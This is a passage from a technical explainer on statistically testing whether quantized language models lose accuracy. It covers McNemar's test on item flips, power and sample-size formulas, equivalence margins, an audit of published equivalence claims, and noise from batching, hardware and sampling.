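| Llama-2-7B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | −2.87 | 8.27 | 0.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Yi-6B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.79 | 8.64 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-70B chat, AWQ, 4-bit | −0.77 | 3.80 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Llama-2-70B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.21 | 3.98 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Yi-34B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.19 | 8.58 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
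| Yi-6B chat, LLM.int8(), 8-bit | +0.79 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

A loss of about 0.8 points is good evidence of damage to Llama-2-70B but weaker evidence of damage to Yi-6B, because Yi-6B has more than twice as many flips. So no fixed threshold in points can separate real changes from noise, even on a single benchmark.

The last row shows a gain, and a difference this large would be rare if rounding had no effect on accuracy. But it is the largest gain among the 28 comparisons, so it needs stronger evidence than a single planned comparison would.

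### Tests of quantized models on 25,282 items

Kübler and colleagues applied the one-sided exact test to quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Small (24B), using six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. The largest is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. The others are BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions). For the 70B model they left out MATH because the software failed to read the baseline's answers properly, leaving 20,282 items.

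Most of the quantized models were ready-made versions from the software company Red Hat. In one case, called KV-FP8, the weights stayed at 16 bits, and only the key-value cache and the attention calculation that uses it were in FP8. The baseline was always the original 16-bit model. The table shows eight of the twelve versions, with all benchmarks combined into one two-by-two table. (Kübler and colleagues also combine the benchmarks in two other ways.)

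| Model and version | b | c | Loss (points) | Standard error (points) | Flip rate (%) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 12.63 | below 0.000001 |
| 8B, FP8 key-value cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 9.03 | 0.000017 |
| 8B, FP8 weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 8.71 | 0.60 |
| 8B, W8A8 | 946 | 941 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 7.46 | 0.46 |
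| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 4.45 | 0.21 |
| 70B, W8A8 | 485 | 362 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 4.18 | 0.000013 |
| 70B, FP8 key-value cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 4.18 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 10.64 | 0.000013 |

For example, the 8B model with the FP8 cache had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, a net loss of 199 items out of 25,282, or 0.79 points. The losses and gains add up to 2,283 flips, so the standard error is √2,283/25,282, or 0.19 points. The net loss is more than four standard errors, and the exact p-value is 0.0000169.

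If you treat the two scores (42.4% and 41.7%) as independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, more than twice the paired standard error. The loss is then only 1.8 standard errors, the one-sided p-value rises to 0.04, and the 95% intervals of the two scores overlap, so a clear result looks doubtful.

Smaller tests would have missed this loss. MATH and MMLU-Pro account for 187 of the 199 items in it. On GPQA and IFEval, gains and losses were equal. On the 756 items of MuSR, the quantized model had 20 gains and 16 losses, so someone who had run only MuSR could have reported a half-point improvement.

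The version with FP8 weights had almost as many flips, 2,201, but they were split almost evenly, and it finished 11 items ahead of the baseline. Kübler and colleagues conclude that this version raises no accuracy concerns at all. That is a little too strong, since the 95% interval still includes a loss of up to 0.3 points. Still, the result is very different from 2,283 flips with 199 more losses than gains.

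According to the paper's summary, the method can confidently detect a loss of 0.3 points. This claim is based on the 70B model with the FP8 cache, where p is 0.025. That is fairly weak evidence because it is one of twelve versions tested. The loss of 0.61 points in the same model's W8A8 version is much more convincing.

McNemar's test also can't identify the cause of a loss. The 70B model's score fell from 57.2% to 17.7% in the 4-bit version, which is not in the table. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the software that ran it, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same model in another program.

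Since only flips affect the result, they also tried removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the unquantized 8B model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these made the test more than 40% shorter but kept 86% of the flips for the 4-bit version and 89% for the FP8 cache. However, scores on the shortened test are no longer comparable with published MMLU-Pro scores, and a loss looks larger in points than it would on the full test.

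### Flips as a measure of damage

In McNemar's test, the number of flips affects only the size of the random error. Dutta and colleagues, who introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models in 2024, think flips also matter in their own right, because a quantized model should be a drop-in replacement for the original and not just as capable. They tested six quantization methods on five chat models and seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed by less than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. They don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, and including such changes would raise the rates on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%.

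Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though models usually get more items right than wrong and a right answer that changes always becomes wrong. One reason is that wrong answers usually have smaller margins, so rounding changes them more often. Another is that the model's second choice is often the right one, so on a four-option question, a wrong answer that changes becomes right more often than the one time in three expected by chance. In the 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B's chat model, about half of the wrong MMLU answers that changed became right. These gains offset 2.4 of the 3.2 points lost, so the score fell by 0.8 points.

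Random noise has the same effect. Dutta and colleagues added small random numbers to the weights of Llama-3-8B and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 53.5%, while 6% of the items flipped.

To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part conversation tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. The more flips a model had on MMLU, the worse it tended to do on MT-Bench compared with its baseline, with a rank correlation of −0.75 among the larger and more capable models. MMLU accuracy was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.36. These results are suggestive, but 80 tasks is a small sample. One 8-bit version of Llama-2-13B scored 6.86 against its baseline's 6.52, which they attribute to inaccurate grading by GPT-4. Such errors could also explain some of the losses. They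 describe flips as only a warning that behavior has changed, which may or may not lead to worse results in use.

Kübler and colleagues make three objections. First, calling a change of up to 2 points negligible is arbitrary, since much smaller losses can be statistically clear. Second, flips also occur without quantization, for example when the same model runs on different hardware. Third, the flip rate has no natural expected value for an undamaged model, so there is nothing to test it against. The share of flips that are losses should be one half for such a model.

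They turned figures that Dutta and colleagues mention into two rules. The first flags a model if it loses more than 2 points, and the second flags it if at least 5% of its items flip. The first rule misses the 8B model with the FP8 cache. The second flags the version with FP8 weights, which shows no loss. Neither flags the 70B model in W8A8, which lost 0.61 points (p = 0.000013) and had a flip rate of 4.18%. Dutta and colleagues did not propose these figures as formal rules, so this is a somewhat unfair test of their position. But it shows that you can't tell from the flip rate whether accuracy has fallen.

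The disagreement is partly about what people want to know. If you care how many answers will be right, the direction of the flips matters, and Kübler and colleagues have the better method. If you have built a product around the original model's answers, you may care that one answer in eleven has gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Equal accuracy is no evidence against such changes. Both measures come from the same table, so there is little reason to report only one.

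### Flips in public results

Amogh Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* examines how common this is in 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline on the same items, using public records of individual answers. The models have between 1.3 and 405 billion parameters. Of these comparisons, 1,398 come from an older public leaderboard, mostly with models that volunteers quantized in 2023, and 309 come from Red Hat's versions of Llama-3.1.

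| | Leaderboard archive | Red Hat versions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference, ignoring direction | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| First median divided by the second | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| McNemar's test below 0.05 (two-sided) | 26.5% | 6.1% |

Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median flip rate was 12.0% and the median net difference was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. When the ratio is calculated for each comparison, excluding those with no net difference, the median is 3.85. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some items still flipped in 128 of these.

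The ratio of about five depends on the number of items, so it is not a fixed property of quantization. On a benchmark with 110 items, a flip rate of 12% gives about 13 flips. If each flip is a coin toss, the typical surplus in one direction is between two and three items, or 2.2 points, and the ratio is again about five. With the same flip rate on LAMBADA's 5,153 passages, coin tosses would give a ratio of about 37. Many of the comparisons in the survey are small, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Identical scores are also unsurprising in small tests, because 14 coin tosses split evenly about 21% of the time.

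The survey is also not a random sample of quantized models. A leaderboard entry exists only if someone chose to submit both versions, and Red Hat evaluated its own products. The fall in the median flip rate from 13.7% to 4.8% therefore reflects larger models and different benchmarks as well as better methods. Singh describes the survey as a record of the evidence in circulation and draws no conclusions from it about the average effect of quantization.

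A paired test requires item-by-item results, which are often missing or unusable. In some cases the leaderboard had run the baseline and the quantized model on different items, which nobody could have known from the published scores. Singh also examined 16 claims by researchers and companies that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Reporting only the counts b and c would have been enough for McNemar's test.

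## How many items are needed to detect a loss or to show there is none

The hypothetical gain of 1.2 points on LAMBADA looked like chance on 1,000 passages (p = 0.18) and like a real effect on all 5,153 (p = 0.001). A test with too few items will usually miss a small real difference. Before running either model, you can calculate how many items are enough if you have a rough estimate of the flip rate.

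### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means they accept missing one such difference in five.

A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell-shaped curve. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50%. For 80%, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The two numbers add up to 2.80. Since the standard error is √(flip rate/N),

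minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √( flip rate / N )

Zhuang and colleagues adapted this formula to 4-bit quantization from sample-size methods that go back to 1968. The formula is slightly conservative because it omits the square of the difference, a small term that reduces the variance. The table gives the result in points.

| Flip rate | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,153 items (LAMBADA) |
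|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | – | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5% | – | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 12.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |

In the two empty cells, the formula gives a difference larger than the flip rate, which is impossible. A comparison with 100 items and a 3% flip rate has about three flips, but McNemar's test needs at least six to reach significance.

Solving for N gives the number of items for a difference you want to find:

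N = 7.85 × flip rate / difference²

At a flip rate of 10%, a somewhat cautious figure for 4-bit models on LAMBADA, detecting a loss of half a point takes about 31,000 items, six times the size of the test set. With the test set's 5,153 passages, the power is about 21% for a true loss of half a point and 62% for a loss of one point.

Kübler and colleagues point out that the number of items needed to detect a loss of 0.2 points with 95% probability depends on the flip rate. Their one-sided test would need about 108,000 items at a flip rate of 4% and 271,000 at 10%. More flips make a loss of a given size harder to detect. If accuracy falls by one point and 4% of items flip, 62.5% of the flips are from right to wrong, and the test would detect the loss on LAMBADA 95% of the time. If 10% flip, only 55% of the flips are from right to wrong, which is much closer to the even split expected by chance.

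The same calculation shows that their claim to detect losses of 0.3 points needs qualification. The claim is based on a 70B model. With that model's number of items and flip rate, a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 0.36 points and about a two-in-three chance of detecting a true loss of 0.3 points.

### Planning with a flip rate you don't know yet

Zhuang and colleagues didn't keep item-by-item results, so they had to assume a flip rate. Their largest difference, 3.2 points on 500 Winogrande items, is below the minimum detectable difference at a flip rate of 10% (4.0 points) but above it at 5% (2.8 points). They stress that a difference below the minimum may still be real, but the test wasn't designed to detect it reliably. They also point out that dividing 500 items into five splits of 100 adds no power, because power depends on the total number of items.

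They recommend writing down the number of items, the assumed flip rate, the significance level and the power before running the models, then publishing b and c so that readers can check the assumed flip rate.

A trial run on other items gives a better estimate than a guess. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) compared 144 models on the development and test sets of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The rates at which pairs of models agreed on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. The development results also predicted which improvements would be significant on the test set. Of the 19 submissions with an estimated power of at least 80%, 14 were significantly better than the earlier model, compared with three of the other 124. LAMBADA has 4,869 development passages that could be used for such a trial run.

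You can't calculate a comparison's power from its own result. If you put the observed difference into the power formula as though it were the true difference, a result with p = 0.05 gives a power of 50% on any benchmark. Card and colleagues advise against this calculation because it only restates the p-value.

### Why small studies exaggerate

An underpowered test sometimes gives a significant result anyway, and then the result is misleading in another way. Suppose a quantized model truly loses half a point, and many teams each test it on their own 1,000 passages. At a flip rate of 10% the standard error is one point, so a team gets a significant result only if it observes a difference of about two points or more. Out of 1,000 teams:

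- About 921 find no significant difference.
- About 72 find a significant loss of at least two points.
- About 7 find a significant *gain* of at least two points.

The significant differences average 2.4 points in size, nearly five times the true loss. None of these teams has made a mistake, but if only the significant results are published, readers will see large losses and a few large gains from a model that is slightly worse than its baseline.

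Card and colleagues consider a similar case with a true improvement of 2 points and a flip rate of 10%. With 500 items, they estimate power at about 25%, and the significant results overstate the improvement by a factor of 1.9 on average. If 50 items flip, the exact test needs a split of at least 33 to 17 for significance, which is already a difference of 3.2 points. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the overstatement falls to a factor of 1.1.

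"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) found that language research commonly used tests too small to reliably detect the improvements being studied. On three of the smaller tests in GLUE, a widely used collection at the time, the average improvement that papers claimed was well below what the test could reliably detect. For MRPC, with 1,725 items, the average claim was 0.63 points and the estimated minimum detectable difference was 1.62.

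### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A small test is less likely to detect a real difference. This hurts a paper that needs to show a significant improvement from a new method, but it helps a paper or model card that presents a quantized model as being as good as the original. If a model truly loses 2 points and 10% of items flip, a test on 100 items will find no significant difference about 90% of the time.

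To support a claim of equality, the test has to start from the opposite assumption. It supposes that the difference *is* large enough to matter and asks whether the data rule that out. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* attributes to Schuirmann and Westlake. *Equivalence Tests*, a practical primer, gives the formulas for comparing two averages. For two models on the same items, let d be the observed loss (negative for a gain) and SE its standard error. The steps are:

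1. Before seeing any results, declare an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that you would still count as no practical loss.
2. Check that a true loss of m or more is implausible: (m − d)/SE has to exceed 1.645.
3. Check that a true gain of m or more is implausible: (m + d)/SE has to exceed 1.645.
4. Call the models equivalent within m only if both checks succeed.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 SE, to lie between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once. If the true loss is m or more, a false claim of equivalence requires the first check to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time.

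The table applies the procedure to the previous section's six LAMBADA comparisons by Dutta and colleagues. They declared no margins, so the last two columns only illustrate the method.

| Model and method | Loss (points) | 90% interval | McNemar's p | Within 2 points? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | 2.87 | 2.21 to 3.53 | below 0.0001 | no | no |
| Yi-6B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.79 | 0.12 to 1.46 | 0.06 | yes | no |
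| Llama-2-70B chat, AWQ, 4-bit | 0.77 | 0.32 to 1.22 | 0.005 | yes | no |
| Llama-2-70B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.67 | 0.49 | yes | yes |
| Yi-34B chat, GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.19 | −0.48 to 0.86 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Yi-6B chat, LLM.int8(), 8-bit | −0.79 | −1.20 to −0.38 | 0.002 | yes | no |

For Yi-6B with GPTQ, McNemar's test shows no significant difference, but the data can't rule out a loss of more than 1 point. Llama-2-70B with AWQ is significantly worse than its baseline but also equivalent to it within 2 points, which is possible because a real loss can be smaller than the equivalence margin.

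The data often support neither conclusion. In the public records that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collects, 69% of the comparisons from the older leaderboard and 78% of those from Red Hat show neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Eleven of the 1,707 comparisons show both.

### How many items an equivalence claim needs

Singh gives this formula for the number of items, assuming that the true difference is zero:

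n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × √(flip rate) / m )²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided test at 5%, and Singh includes the 0.842 to get a power of 80%. But an equivalence test can fail in two ways, because the sample may by chance show too large a loss or too large a gain. With 0.842, each failure has a probability of 20%, so the power is only 60%. To get 80%, each probability must be 10%, which requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282 and using about 39% more items.

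The table shows both versions. The flip rates are the medians in Singh's records, except for LAMBADA, where 10% is an assumption.

| Benchmark | Items available | Flip rate | 2 points, Singh | 2 points, true 80% | 1 point, Singh | 1 point, true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 756 | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 2,076 | 2,880 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 5.3% | 827 | 1,150 | 3,305 | 4,580 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 4,735 | 6,560 |
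| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 10% | 1,546 | 2,140 | 6,183 | 8,560 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 8,656 | 11,990 |

Singh's numbers are correct for the simpler claim that the loss is smaller than the margin, with no limit on the gain. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and it is what most people want to know about a quantized model. Showing it on LAMBADA takes about 1,550 passages with a 2-point margin. With a 1-point margin, it takes about 6,200, which is more than the test set contains.

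Showing full equivalence within one point takes even more items. At a flip rate of 10%, a quantized model with the same true accuracy as its baseline would pass on the full LAMBADA test less than half the time. At a flip rate of 4%, as in the 70B models above, about 3,430 passages are enough. If the test has too few items, no result can pass, because the 90% interval is wider than the margins even when the two scores are identical. For a 2-point margin and a 10% flip rate, the minimum is about 680 items.

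All these figures assume no true difference. If the model loses one point and the margin is two, the true loss is only one point from the margin, so the test again needs about 6,200 items. Singh therefore describes the table as a lower bound.

The number of items needed depends on the flip rate, not on how hard the benchmark is. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but Singh's median flip rate for GPQA is 4.8%, so the same formula gives 749 items for a 2-point margin, compared with 2,164 for MMLU.

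The flip rates are less dependable than the precise item counts suggest. The MMLU-Pro rate comes from only five comparisons. When Kübler and colleagues had an 8B model write out its answers to MMLU-Pro, 20.5% of items flipped at 4 bits, about four times Singh's median. At that rate, a 1-point margin requires 17,600 items, more than the benchmark has. Measuring the flip rate of your own pair of models is safer than taking one from a table.

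With the corrected constant, showing equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a difference at the same margin, the opposite of what Singh says. At a 10% flip rate, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,960 items and showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,140.

### An audit of published equivalence claims

Singh also checked whether published claims of equality meet this standard. The claims came from research papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation. Singh fixed the rules and a list of 17 claims before calculating any verdicts. One claim later dropped out because its recorded quotation didn't appear in the source, which left the 16 mentioned earlier.

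None of the 16 sources declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured number, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. None released the item-by-item results behind its claim, although three Red Hat model cards released them for other benchmarks.

Five claims were impossible to assess. For example, the main evidence in the LLM.int8() paper is a chart without readable numbers, and the relevant sentence in the AWQ paper is about image captions, which have no right or wrong answers to count.

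For the other 11, Singh compared the number of items with the number required for a 2-point margin, using the public records to fill in the missing flip rates. Ten had enough items at any flip rate in the middle half of the comparable records. The exception was the GPTQ paper by Frantar and colleagues, which used 1,838 items from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. It needed 2,010 at the median flip rate, but the requirement ranged from 1,364 to 4,328, so Singh treats the shortfall as uncertain. With the corrected constant, the ten still have enough items, but the GPTQ paper falls just short even at the low end of the range, which rises to about 1,890.

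Most of these evaluations were therefore large enough for a 2-point margin, which Singh calls a weak test. The more serious problem is that readers can't run the test themselves, because they have neither the margin nor the flips. Singh doesn't say that any of the claims are false, and thinks several are very probably correct. The audit's 16 sources are too few and too selectively chosen to describe the whole field.

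The audit's history is a good argument for fixing the margin first, because the number of flagged claims changed while the evidence behind them stayed the same. The first count used a 2-point margin and flagged one claim. Singh then reinterpreted the rules and used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the count to five. After a further correction the count was four, which stood for ten days until Singh withdrew it, reasoning that a measured result is not a tolerance anyone has agreed to.

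### "Task-lossless" quantization

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) call a quantized model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the original model's natural variation between runs. Many models choose each word partly at random, so even an unquantized model's score varies, by about 1% of its value according to the paper. In practice, they require a recovery (the quantized score divided by the original score) of at least 99%, averaged over seven scores and three runs.

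By this standard, models can be very small. Llama-3.3-70B passes with an average of 3.59 bits per weight. Its scores were:

| Score | 16 bits | 3.59 bits | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 93.45 | 92.70 | 99.2% |
| GSM8K | 93.38 | 93.33 | 99.9% |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 94.52 | 93.48 | 98.9% |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 88.78 | 89.28 | 100.6% |
| IFEval, single instructions | 92.37 | 92.69 | 100.3% |
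| MMLU, with written reasoning | 86.39 | 85.19 | 98.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.78 | 68.25 | 96.4% |
| Average | | | 99.1% |

The loss of 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro is almost certainly real. If each run used all 12,032 questions, the loss is more than four standard errors even when the two scores are treated as independent, and a paired test would probably show it more clearly. The model passes because the average combines this loss with six better results, two of them from the same benchmark, IFEval. The model would fail if each benchmark had its own 2-point equivalence margin.

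Using natural variation to set the permitted loss is also a problem, because random variation averages out over many runs but a systematic loss does not. A user who asks thousands of questions will get about 1% fewer right answers from a model with 99% recovery, however much single runs vary. A noisier evaluation would also permit a larger loss. The fixed threshold of 99% prevents that, but it applies to the observed average and doesn't account for its uncertainty. On LAMBADA alone, with a baseline of 74% and a flip rate of 10%, the threshold would permit a loss of 0.74 points, and a model that was truly one point worse would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

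In its favor, the standard has a stated numerical threshold, which none of the 16 sources in Singh's audit had. It also suits someone who wants the smallest model whose overall performance is hard to tell from the original's. Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks a "blunt instrument" for models this close to the original, and also propose a stricter standard based on the probabilities of individual tokens. One of their experiments shows why accuracy may not be enough. A task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B was as accurate as the original on GSM8K but wrote 2.2% more tokens of reasoning per problem. The difference was highly significant, and it makes the model slightly more expensive to run.

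### Who should choose the margin

The margin can't be calculated from statistics alone, because it depends on how much a wrong answer matters to the user. A two-point loss on LAMBADA means 103 more passages answered wrong. That may be acceptable to someone who needs the model to fit on a laptop, but too much for a company that only wants to cut its server costs. One of the vendor documents in Singh's audit sets no limit because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

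That is a good reason to leave the decision to users, but they need the data to make it. A publisher of a quantized model benefits from a wide margin, and can always pass by choosing the margin after seeing the interval. A publisher that wants to call a model equivalent should therefore declare and justify the margin beforehand. In any case, it can publish the number of items and the counts b and c, from which any reader can calculate the 90% interval. The reader's margin has to exceed the distance from zero to the further end of that interval. For Yi-6B with GPTQ that distance is 1.46 points, so a reader who had decided to accept up to 2 points could use the model, but not one who had decided on 1 point.

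## Variation between runs: hardware, batching, sampling and calibration data

All the tests so far start from a fixed list of right and wrong answers. If the evaluators had run the same two models again, or quantized the baseline again, some of those answers would have been different. Most published comparisons report one run of one quantized copy, and this hides three kinds of variation:

| Kind of variation | What varies | Repetition that measures it |
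|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The order in which the hardware adds numbers | The same test with another batch size, GPU or software |
| Sampling | The words a model picks at random | The same test with several independent answers per item |
| Quantization | The calibration sample, and so the rounded weights | The quantization itself, with new calibration text, and then the test |

No repetition in the table measures the error that comes from having few items, because every run uses the same items.

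### Why a model can change its answer at temperature zero

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. Even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, the same input sometimes gives different answers. This happens because computers round the results of additions, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has room for only every second whole number between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. (GPUs usually add with more digits and round at the end, so real discrepancies are much smaller, but they arise in the same way.)

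Each activation in a language model is a sum of many products. GPUs add these products in parts and then combine the results. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, according to which the way the software splits a sum depends on the batch size, the number of texts the GPU processes together. The answer to one question can therefore depend on how many other questions the model is answering at the same time. The paper also cites Yuan et al. (2025), who found that changing the hardware or numerical precision can alter the generated text.

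A discrepancy in the last digit changes a token only if the top two candidates are almost tied. A LAMBADA item usually has one or a few tokens where this can happen, while a written answer has hundreds or thousands. Suppose one token in a thousand is close enough to a tie to change. A one-token answer then changes in one item in a thousand, but a 1,000-token answer changes about 63% of the time, and everything after the first changed token may be different too. The final result often stays the same, but not always. Kübler and colleagues report that Yuan et al. measured accuracy differences of up to 9% between supposedly equivalent runs of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

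### Four changes that should make no difference

Kübler and colleagues measured this effect for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 25,282 items they used for its quantized versions. Their baseline ran at 16 bits on eight H100 GPUs. They then ran the unquantized model four more times, once with the same command and three times with a change that is lossless in theory.

| Change | Difference from the baseline (points) | Standard error (points) | Flip rate (%) | One-sided p for a loss |
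|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | +0.02 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| One GPU instead of eight | +0.01 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.56 |
| An older type of GPU (A100) | +0.14 | 0.10 | 2.73 | 0.92 |
| Different software (Transformers) | +0.08 | 0.10 | 2.76 | 0.79 |

The flip rate of 1.31% means that about 330 answers changed between right and wrong, although the model and command were the same. The total score hardly changed because gains and losses nearly canceled, but scores on individual benchmarks changed more. On the 756 items of MuSR, the run on A100 GPUs beat the baseline by 0.53 points, or four items. The version with the FP8 cache gained half a point on MuSR, which is no larger than the effect of using a different GPU.

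All four reruns scored slightly higher than the baseline, but the four comparisons aren't independent because they share the same baseline run. If that run scored a little low by chance, everything compared with it looks a little better. The same applies to any table that compares a dozen quantized versions with a single run of the original.

Some quantized models have flip rates not far above these. Llama-3.3-70B with FP8 weights and activations, for example, flipped 3.2% of items. But Kübler and colleagues reran only the 8B baseline, and the 70B model may have a lower noise floor.

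### Batch dependence in 8-bit models

Some kinds of quantization magnify numerical noise. Abbas and colleagues tested six models with fewer than two billion parameters on 500 items from HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. They batched the same items in four ways, including one at a time. In a second experiment, they ran three of the models on one item at a time and varied only the padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to the length of the longest one.

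| Share of choices that changed | 16 bits | LLM.int8() | NF4 (4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After rearranging the batches | at most 0.6% | 0.8% to 6.4% | at most 0.4% |
| After adding padding | at most 0.4% | 2.2% to 5.6% | at most 0.2% |

Repeating an identical batch arrangement with LLM.int8() changed no answers. The method is therefore deterministic, but its answer to an item depends on which other items share the batch.

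For comparison, they counted how many choices changed when they quantized each model from 16 bits with LLM.int8(). Rearranging the 8-bit batches changed 57% to 119% as many choices as quantization did, and more than quantization in two of the six models. A list of the items that 8-bit quantization "broke" in such a model therefore partly reflects how the batches were arranged.

Abbas and colleagues suspected two parts of LLM.int8() of making the result for one text depend on the others in its batch. The first uses the whole batch to choose which activation dimensions contain extreme values and should stay at 16 bits, which is an obvious way for one text to affect another. The second rounds the remaining activations to 8-bit integers. With the special treatment of extreme values switched off, rearranging the batches still changed some choices in five of the six models (up to 5.8%). In the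 sixth, switching it off damaged the model so much that the result is hard to interpret. Keeping the activations at 16 bits removed the dependence in all six. Rounding the activations is therefore enough to cause it, although the experiment can't show how much the selection of extreme values adds under normal settings.

Rounding activations to 8 bits can amplify small differences between batches. If an activation is 41.499 in one batch and 41.501 in another, it rounds to 41 in the first and 42 in the second, so a difference of 0.002 becomes a difference of 1. NF4 rounds only the weights, and does so once before the test, so every batch uses the same rounded weights.

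The effect is much larger in generated text. Abbas and colleagues had SmolLM2-1.7B respond to 520 harmful requests at temperature zero, with at most 64 tokens per response, first in the original order and then in a shuffled one. The responses were identical in both orders for 92% of requests at 16 bits and 4% with LLM.int8(). Their keyword detector, which labels each response as a refusal or not, gave different labels in the two orders for one request at 16 bits and 35 with LLM.int8().

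Those 35 changes nearly canceled, with 15 refusals only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled one. Quantization raised the measured refusal rate by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other. Batch dependence mostly adds flips here and does not create a false overall effect, but it could easily hide or imitate a one-point difference. An evaluator can at least keep the order, batch size and padding the same for both models, and repeat the 8-bit run in a shuffled order to see how far the score moves.

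These experiments cover one implementation and only small models, which may have more near-ties than large ones, so they aren't evidence that every 8-bit method behaves this way.

### Item noise and answer noise

Above temperature zero, a model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Wang splits the resulting uncertainty into two parts. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gets item i right, and p̄ the average of these probabilities over all items. The variance of a single mark is then

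p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is item noise, which Wang calls data noise. It exists because some items are easier than others, so that another set of items would have given another score. The second is answer noise (Wang's "prediction noise"), and it exists because the model may answer the same item differently next time. With K independent answers per item and N items, the standard error of the average score is

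SE = √( (item variance + answer variance / K) / N )

On a 500-item benchmark, a baseline might answer half of the items correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an expected score of 70%. The item variance is 0.04 and the answer variance is 0.17, which add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3. If quantization raises the probability of a correct answer by 5 points on half of the items in each group and lowers it by 5 points on the rest, the two models have the same expected score. The formula also works for the difference between their scores, using the item variance of the difference (0.0025) and the sum of the two models' answer variances (0.3375).

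| Answers per item | Standard error of the baseline's score (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Averaging over runs helps far more with the difference between the quantized model and the baseline than with the baseline's own score. Pairing has already removed most of the item noise from the difference, leaving mainly answer noise, which averaging can reduce as far as the budget allows. The baseline's own score still contains item noise, so averaging soon stops helping.

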